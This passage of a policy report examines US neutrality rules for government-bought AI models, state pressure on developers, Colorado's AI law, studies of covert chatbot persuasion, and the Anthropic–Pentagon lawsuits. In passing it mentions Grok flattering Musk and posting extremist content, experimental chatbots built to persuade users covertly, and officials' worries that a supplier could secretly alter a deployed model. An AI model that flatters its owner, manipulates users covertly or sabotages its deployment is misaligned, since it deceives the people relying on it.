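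Adding examples from the other side would be better than removing the existing ones. Removal is easy, as Vought showed when he left DEI out of his memo's version of the principles, and Axios noted that the word "woke" appears in the memo only in the title of Trump's order. But removing the examples also removes the only guidance on what the rule means. An official who had just read about both Gemini's images of Vikings and Grok's posts about South Africa would find it harder to pretend that the rule covered only one of them.

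### Secret tests

An agency that keeps its test secret can first decide which supplier it wants to fail, then choose a panel or grader that produces that result, and suspend the model for bias while the supplier learns only that it failed.

No US agency is known to have used a secret political test in this way. This is only mildly reassuring, because agencies have had little time to use the testing power in GSA's final clause, which took effect in October 2026, and outsiders would have trouble detecting a rigged test with unpublished methods.

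### Selective enforcement

A government can also enforce a good rule against its opponents and overlook the same conduct by its friends. Each decision may be defensible by itself, so the favouritism becomes visible only when someone compares the cases. Even then, officials can usually find some difference between the cases to justify the unequal treatment.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation compare the government's treatment of xAI and Anthropic. Besides Grok's "white genocide" and "MechaHitler" episodes, they cite answers from November 2025 in which Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The groups say that neither the FTC nor the Trump administration investigated or penalised xAI for these incidents, and that the Pentagon gave the company a $200 million contract shortly after the MechaHitler episode. In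 February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology.

The contrast is weaker evidence about neutrality rules than the groups suggest. News of xAI's contract came nine days before Trump signed the order on woke AI, and the Pentagon gave contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that summer. The dispute with Anthropic was about limits on military use of its models, not a failed test for political slant. There is no known case of an agency enforcing the Unbiased AI Principles against one supplier while excusing another. But Trump's words do show that a president may treat a company's supposed politics as a reason to act against it. An official applying a vague neutrality rule under such a president will know which companies the president dislikes and can scrutinise them first.

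### Informal pressure

Officials can put pressure on a developer without a neutrality rule. They can pick an answer they dislike, write to the company demanding its records, and mention a law that might apply. Responding takes lawyers and time, and the letter draws press coverage. The company may decide to change the answer, and since nobody has issued an order, a court may have nothing to review.

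In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, used a neutrality rule to favour one side. Someone had asked several chatbots to "rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism", and ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last. His office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* announces letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, although it doesn't list Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that ranked Trump last. Bailey demanded all internal records on how the companies select or censor inputs, an explanation of whether they train their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently, and documents showing why the chatbots appeared to "deliberately down rank" Trump.

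He relied on Missouri's consumer-protection law, arguing that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral. He also suggested that they could lose a federal "safe harbor" that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

The ranking depends on how much weight each fact deserves, so it is not the "straightforward historical question" Bailey called it. Bailey pointed to Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and to the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states. The chatbots cited Trump's use of the word "shylock", an antisemitic slur, and his connection with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, according to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*. All of this is relevant, and a better answer might have set out both lists and declined to rank anyone. But Bailey objected to Trump's place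 in the ranking and threatened legal consequences, which makes this the clearest documented case of a state official using the language of neutrality to defend one politician. There is no public evidence that the companies changed their answers in response.

Bailey presented the letters as a continuation of *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit in which his state accused federal officials of coercing social media companies into suppressing speech. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* finds a similar contradiction between Bailey and Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee. In March 2025, Jordan asked 16 technology companies for records of any contact in which the Biden administration pushed them to censor AI. Jordan suspected that the companies had restricted their models too much, while Bailey, as Platformer reads him, complained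 that they had not restricted them enough on the subject of Trump.

Members of Congress from both parties have put political pressure on AI companies by writing to them. In July 2025 Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, urged the heads of the leading developers to resist Trump's order and ignore political pressure. That October Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, wrote to Google after Gemma, one of its open-weight models, generated a fabricated accusation of sexual misconduct against her. She called this part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google soon withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, and said it had never meant people to use the model there for factual questions. The withdrawal followed Blackburn's letter, but the false accusation gave Google a good reason to act whatever it thought of her claim about bias.

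Complaints from officials to AI companies can do some good. In 2024, five states complained after Grok gave out wrong ballot deadlines, and xAI responded by directing users to an official voting website. Anyone can look up the correct ballot deadline, but there is no correct ranking of presidents, so a company that gives in to an official's complaint about a ranking is adopting that official's opinion.

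People can also easily mistake a policy change for the result of political pressure. Meta announced the main overhaul of its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, before the FTC called for complaints about online censorship later that year. The three groups nevertheless suggest that the FTC's call led Meta to loosen those rules.

### Spillover to the public

A rule for government purchases can change the answers other users get if a developer sells the same model to all its customers. Suppose an agency tells a developer that its model leans left on immigration. Adding a line to the agency's system prompt would affect only the agency's users, but retraining the model could spread the agency's view of immigration to millions of people who have no contract with the government.

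No developer is known to have altered its public model to satisfy Trump's order. OpenAI and Anthropic both published political bias evaluations in the four months after he signed it, and may have been responding to it. But Anthropic had been training Claude towards even-handedness since early 2024, and both companies had commercial reasons to avoid annoying half their American users. Spillover could also benefit the public, for example if a federal buyer persuaded a developer to fix a model that wrote better essays for one party than for the other.

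### Colorado and the same charge in reverse

Republicans make much the same accusation against state laws on AI discrimination, and their main example is Colorado's. KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) describes the state's 2024 act, which was meant to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", where a computer system's biased results put certain groups at a disadvantage. The act required developers of "high-risk" systems, used for decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care or money, to disclose information and reduce the risks.

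Trump singled out Colorado's AI law in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, the day Vought issued his memo. He told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC had 90 days but took more than six months. It responded with its July proposal on accuracy, which covers both companies' hidden agendas and states' anti-discrimination laws. When it published the proposal, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law appeared to "coerce" companies into advancing "the state's ideological objectives".

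xAI challenged Colorado's AI law in court on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said it was illegal to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", in a statement carried by MLex's *US DOJ joins xAI lawsuit challenging Colorado AI law* (2026).

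The Justice Department made two specific complaints about Colorado's act. The act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, which the department said would push them to treat people differently by race or sex. It also exempted some discrimination designed to advance "diversity". The second complaint had merit, because Colorado's legislators had written a value that one side prefers into the exemption, much as Trump wrote a value that one side dislikes into his definition of dogma.

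The first complaint holds for some hiring tools but not others. If a tool scores women lower because it learned from an employer's biased past decisions, correcting it could make it both fairer and more accurate. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding it was biased against women. But if the scores predict performance equally well for both sexes, evening them out makes the tool somewhat less accurate, and a company that did this secretly while advertising accuracy would fit the FTC's description of deception. Colorado's act didn't order anyone to keep such a change secret. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that a company could comply with both governments by prominently telling users what its system prioritises.

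On 27 April a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the act until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled. The legislature then replaced the act with SB 26-189, which passed the state House by 57 votes to 6. Democrats hold only 43 of the 65 seats, so some Republicans must have voted for it. From January 2027, developers must document their systems, and the businesses that use them must notify people affected by important decisions. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each. The new law divides responsibility for discrimination that other state laws already forbid, and doesn't set its own standard for discrimination.

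The FTC acknowledged that Colorado had "materially revised" the law but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns". That claim is hard to accept because the new version consists largely of paperwork and notice requirements. The International Center for Law & Economics, which wants tighter limits on FTC enforcement, said it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to also obey the FTC Act.

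Ordinary safety training can attract the same accusation. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that under the FTC's proposal, a company that trains its chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers may be breaking the law. A developer may see a chatbot's refusal to write insults about a religious group as basic decency, but the FTC could see it as an undisclosed objective. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the agency to withdraw the proposal.

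A fair test would be whether the FTC applies its theory to Republican states. Thirty states, many of them conservative, regulate deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) in elections, and a developer that blocks these deepfakes also steers its outputs away from what users asked for. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation predict that the FTC will leave those laws alone. The prediction is plausible but untested, since the agency hasn't brought a case under the proposal.

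### The case for the requirement

Defenders of Trump's order argue that the government, as a customer, can set terms for the models it buys. A company can tell its advertising agency what tone to use, and a department can tell the people who write its leaflets to leave out their own politics. A chatbot on a government website is closer to a leaflet than to a newspaper. Even the three groups accept that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys, because the government can generally choose what speech to adopt as its own. If it could not set such terms, it would have to accept whatever politics came with the product.

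They also say that the order is narrower than its critics suggest and requires little more than honesty about the product. It targets developers who intentionally encode political judgments, and it leaves users free to ask for one-sided material. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* includes this distinction in its summary of the memo. *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) describes Vought's memo mainly as a set of transparency requirements.

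The most interesting argument for the order is that leaving developers alone isn't neutral either. Nobody elected the people at Google who decided what mixture of people Gemini should draw, or the people at xAI who decided which sources Grok should distrust. Some of the best support for this argument comes from the three groups opposing the order, who insist that developers cannot complete post-training without making choices that encode human values. They conclude that the government must not interfere with those choices, but a defender of the order can accept the premise and conclude that a public body should be able to refuse the resulting model.

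Finally, a defender can point out that unequal results don't prove partisan enforcement. In the 2025 user ratings, both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned left. If they are right, an impartial official would find more left-leaning answers to correct than right-leaning ones.

The purchasing argument is strong, but it covers only what the government buys. It gives the FTC no authority over a chatbot that a private citizen uses at home, and Trump's order said the government should hesitate to regulate such products. The argument about intent fits the order better than it fits what followed, because the Energy Department's clause also covers unintended slant. A measured lean to the left would justify correcting the models that have one, using a test that anyone could repeat and that applied equally to Grok, but it would not justify Bailey's letters, which relied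 on one question about one politician.

### How much a slanted chatbot can change

How much a slanted model matters depends partly on whether it changes what people think or do. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Americans, about half from each party, talk to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally, and didn't tell participants which version they were using.

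In one task, people learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, and could revise their plans after discussing them with the chatbot. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave education 5.0 points more and public safety 6.6 points less. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't.

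The liberal chatbot didn't increase support for subjects liberals favour any more than the neutral one did, apparently because the neutral one had already moved people that way. The study was also small, and it required participants to exchange at least three messages with the chatbot in each task. Still, the budget task resembles something a civil servant might do with an agency's chatbot, and nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on how to divide the money.

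Newer models are very persuasive when they are used to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But these encounters were openly persuasive, whereas a company or official who wanted to influence the public quietly would need people to absorb the message during ordinary use of the model.

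In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot service and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and ended with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. A control group used the ordinary chatbot and ended with a conversation about autumn.

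| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Plausible range for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert arguments had little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to make them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, which raised the figure to 60%. If the arguments affected only those people, the average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, roughly a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over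 time.

These results make secret mass persuasion through everyday chatbot use look much less alarming than the earlier experiments did. But they cover only one policy, which few Americans think about much, and a chatbot that could try to persuade users only when the conversation gave it an opportunity. A model that slants its answers to political questions has that opportunity whenever someone asks one.

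Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer to that situation. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a positive view of it and others a balanced one. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This effect was much smaller than that of open persuasion but several times that of the covert arguments. An official who used a neutrality rule to favour one side would therefore probably have the most influence over people who ask a chatbot political questions themselves, including government staff who use one to help make decisions.

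## The Anthropic lawsuits over political retaliation

Until 2026, nobody knew whether US courts would stop officials from punishing an AI developer for its supposed politics. The main test so far came that March, when Anthropic sued the Trump administration. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human. The dispute was about these uses, not Claude's political answers, but Trump attacked the company's politics when he ordered agencies to drop it, so the courts had to consider whether politics was the reason for the order.

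### From a contract dispute to a government-wide ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for the military had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. For example, it permitted offensive cyber operations. The military policy always prohibited the two disputed uses, but only by contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or enforce the policy through the software.

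In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. GSA's March draft clause contained a similar term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

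Both sides also argued their case in public. Amodei published a long essay in January and gave an interview to The New York Times in February. On 24 February, Hegseth met him, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

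At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military, and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. About an hour after the post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

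Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA removed Claude from a service it offers other agencies, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's models. Both agencies also write neutrality clauses.

Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in notices that the company received on 4 March. He invoked two laws, from 2010 and 2018, that let the government exclude suppliers that might sabotage its computer systems. That same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

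Anthropic had to file two cases, both on 9 March, because the 2018 law sends all challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The designation under the 2010 law rests on different legal authority, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to that court, and the company challenged it in California, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

### Judge Lin's ruling

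Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in a summary judgment, a decision made without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that the Constitution protected what it said or did, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment.

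The government argued that the case involved only a disagreement over contract terms, not speech. Lin replied that Amodei had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a negotiation. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter people. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

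Lin inferred the motive largely from what officials had written. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in the same posts that announced its punishment, one day after Amodei's public refusal. In a four-page memo, the only analysis supporting the designation, Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin thought announcing the penalties on social media before the formal process began made sense only as a way to make an example of the company.

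The government could still have won by proving it would have taken the same measures without the speech. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently, but Lin was not persuaded. The two restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. The government's lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed. If that was the real concern, accepting the Pentagon's term would not have removed it.

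The meeting of 24 February is the best evidence against Lin's conclusion. At that meeting, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic rejected the contract term, not if it kept talking to the press. The Pentagon would therefore plausibly have excluded the company for the refusal alone. But that does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why an aircraft maker could not use it for civilian work.

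Courts usually give the government more freedom to act against its employees and contractors over their speech than against members of the public. Lin held that this lenient standard did not apply, because cutting a company off from every agency and from many private customers is not an ordinary contracting decision. She added that the government would have lost under that standard too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

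Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. It had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first explaining why and letting it respond. Advance notice might have let Anthropic correct a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which claimed that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government later abandoned the memo's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

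The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as a rule about covert acts such as planting malicious code, which did not fit a supplier that had openly insisted on its contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to follow the law's procedures. He told Congress that no milder measures would work but did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating with the company. Michael dated it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

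Hegseth's order to contractors was the easiest part of the case, since the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The Justice Department had already described the designation far more narrowly than Hegseth's post did. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists the department's assurances to the court, including that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers and to write software for a national security system.

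Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to order all agencies to stop using its products. She found that the company had cited a few purchasing statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his authority. She still barred agencies from carrying out his order because it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process. She dismissed claims against agencies that had done nothing and some claims against others that had taken only interim steps.

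The ruling does not entitle Anthropic to government contracts. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and agencies can still end their contracts with the company for lawful reasons.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In Washington, three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war.

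At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas was more interested in whether the Pentagon could rely on the model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying "Forget about all the crazy rhetoric" and reports his point that officials would still worry about an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer said that Anthropic might announce new limits in the future.

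On 25 September, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, upheld the exclusion. Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas reasoned that this left officials unsure whether the model would work as they needed.

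Lin had attached much less importance to similar facts. The refusals she described occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation came from an Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier. Before the government imposed any penalty, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

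The 2018 law is also broader than the 2010 one because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate how it works. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

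The majority's approach could cover many suppliers. Katsas counted Claude's training to respect values such as privacy and political freedom among Anthropic's restrictions, and other leading developers also train their models to follow guidelines and refuse some requests. Anthropic's case involved actual refusals and a live dispute, but an official who wanted to exclude another company could probably find a request that its model had refused. But the 2018 law requires the official to determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available, which would be hard to argue about a chatbot that slants its answers on taxes.

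Katsas rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to object. The 2018 law allows notice and objections to come after an exclusion when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. On 4 June, three months after the exclusion began, Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider.

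He also rejected the retaliation claim. He wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it supported tighter AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of George H. W. Bush, dissented. She had been openly sceptical at the May hearing, where she focused on words in the 2018 law such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" and asked whether there was any evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor. Law & Crime quotes her as saying she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness". If the law requires a malicious supplier, the exclusion is very hard to defend. Lin, who had the Pentagon's record of its separate designation before her, found no concrete reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

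### Where the rulings conflict

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
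| Notice to the company | Should have come before the penalties | Could come afterwards |
| Outcome | Agencies may not carry out the measures | The Pentagon may exclude Claude |

The government can obey both rulings. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The Treasury can continue to use Claude, and a defence contractor can use it for civilian customers.

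The rulings are harder to reconcile as accounts of what happened. Hegseth made both designations in the same week, with similar effects on Anthropic's military business. Yet Lin found that he had acted because of the company's speech, and Katsas because of its refusal. They also focused on different speech. Katsas contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's support for AI regulation, which had not previously led the company to lose its government work. Lin considered its public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, which better fits the timing of the designations. But Katsas has the stronger case on the contract term, since Hegseth had told officials to put it in every AI contract.

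On due process, Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own decisions. In August that court had ruled for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Lin cited the decision for the rule that the government must normally let a company respond before giving it such a label, unless there is a specific need for urgency. She saw no such need in Anthropic's case.

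Neither court can overrule the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government challenged her March injunction. When she issued her August judgment, that appeal was on hold because both sides had asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit. If the two appeals courts disagree, only the Supreme Court can settle it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, preferably before all the court's judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped required steps and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's. The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels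 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also give the judges reasons to rehear the case.

### Reactions to the ban

Opposition to the government's measures crossed party lines. The libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google filed or joined briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. After the court's April order, the conservative magazine National Review published *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, which called the supply-chain label "plain old bullying".

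The only brief from outside the government that supported the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. After Lin's August ruling, Thayer (2026) agreed with her in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the words "national security" should not end a court's review. But he argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital military supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but it does not justify banning Claude at the Treasury.

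### What a supplier called partisan can expect

A supplier that officials accuse of being partisan can win in court, but its chances depend on what the officials do to it. Suppose a developer publicly calls the Energy Department's neutrality clause a political loyalty test and refuses to sign it. If the department buys from a competitor that will sign, neither ruling would probably help the developer much. Katsas would regard the refusal to sign as the reason for the department's choice, and Lin accepts that agencies can choose their suppliers. If the president then called the developer "radical left" and banned it from every agency, Lin's ruling would be a strong precedent for the developer, although judges elsewhere would not have to follow it.

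This lets officials exclude a company they dislike by writing a term it is unlikely to accept, applying the term to everyone, and acting only when the company refuses. The "any lawful use" term had that effect on Anthropic, whether or not anyone intended it. A strict neutrality clause could do the same to a developer that admits no model is completely neutral.

Officials could also be more discreet than Trump and Hegseth, who announced their reasons publicly. In a separate case in 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim against an executive order that contained no retaliatory language, despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. If an agency suspended a model after a secret test, as GSA's clause permits, a court would have even less evidence of retaliation. The supplier would have to prove that its speech was a substantial reason for the suspension, and the agency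 could respond that the failed test was sufficient reason.

Going to court is also slow and expensive. Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court in less than three weeks, but the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's exclusion in force throughout the case. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits against the government while its defence business was in doubt. A small company that resells someone else's model would probably sign whatever the agency asked for.

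Neither court decided whether a neutrality clause is constitutional. Unlike a neutrality clause, which concerns what a model may write, the "any lawful use" term concerned what the Pentagon could do with Claude. Lin protected the public statements of Anthropic and its chief executive but did not decide whether Claude's answers are protected speech. She also left open Anthropic's claim that the government had engaged in viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. That claim is the closest to the question a neutrality clause would raise, because an agency applying such a clause has to judge the opinions in a model's answers.

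## What the US Constitution allows government to require of model outputs

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting freedom of speech, and it protects companies as well as people. No court has decided how it applies to a neutrality clause in an AI contract, and by early December 2026 apparently nobody had sued over Trump's order. Older cases about newspapers, clinics, artists and a trash hauler suggest how a judge would approach such a clause. What the government may require depends largely on whether it is regulating everyone's models, buying a model for its own use, or pressing a company to change its model's answers.

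### Regulating everyone's models

If Congress required every public chatbot to give both main parties' views equal space, the nearest precedent would be *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, because deciding what goes into a newspaper is its editors' job. The law's supporters had argued that a few media empires had gained the power to manipulate public opinion. The Court took that worry seriously but held that the state could not address it by taking over editors' decisions.

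Broadcasters have less protection. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Court upheld parts of the fairness doctrine, which required radio and television stations to cover public issues fairly and offer airtime to people they had attacked. It did so mainly because frequencies are scarce, so the government has to choose who may broadcast. Nobody needs a government licence to launch a chatbot, and in 1997 the Court refused to extend the weaker protection for broadcasting to the internet. A defender of the chatbot law could argue that very few companies can afford to train a leading model, but starting a big newspaper was expensive too.

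In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), five Supreme Court justices applied the reasoning of *Tornillo* to social media. Texas had barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and its officials said the platforms were silencing conservatives. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the law would probably fail as applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, because a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". She reached that conclusion without relying on the strictest constitutional test, since even the milder one requires a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and rebalancing opinion is not such an interest.

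Texas's complaint about social media closely resembles Trump's complaint about chatbots, so *Moody* is the best precedent for a developer fighting a general neutrality law. But the Court sent the case back because the lower courts had not examined everything the law covered, and three justices called Kagan's comments on the feeds nonbinding. Those comments also concerned platforms that choose among other people's posts according to their own written standards, whereas a chatbot composes new text that nobody at the company reads before the user does.

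### Whether a model's answers are speech

Judge Anne Conway confronted that difference in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot. In May 2025 she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to an AP report carried by the Free Speech Center. She objected partly because the company had compared chatbots with other protected media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, so the ruling was less unfavorable to developers than the headlines suggested.

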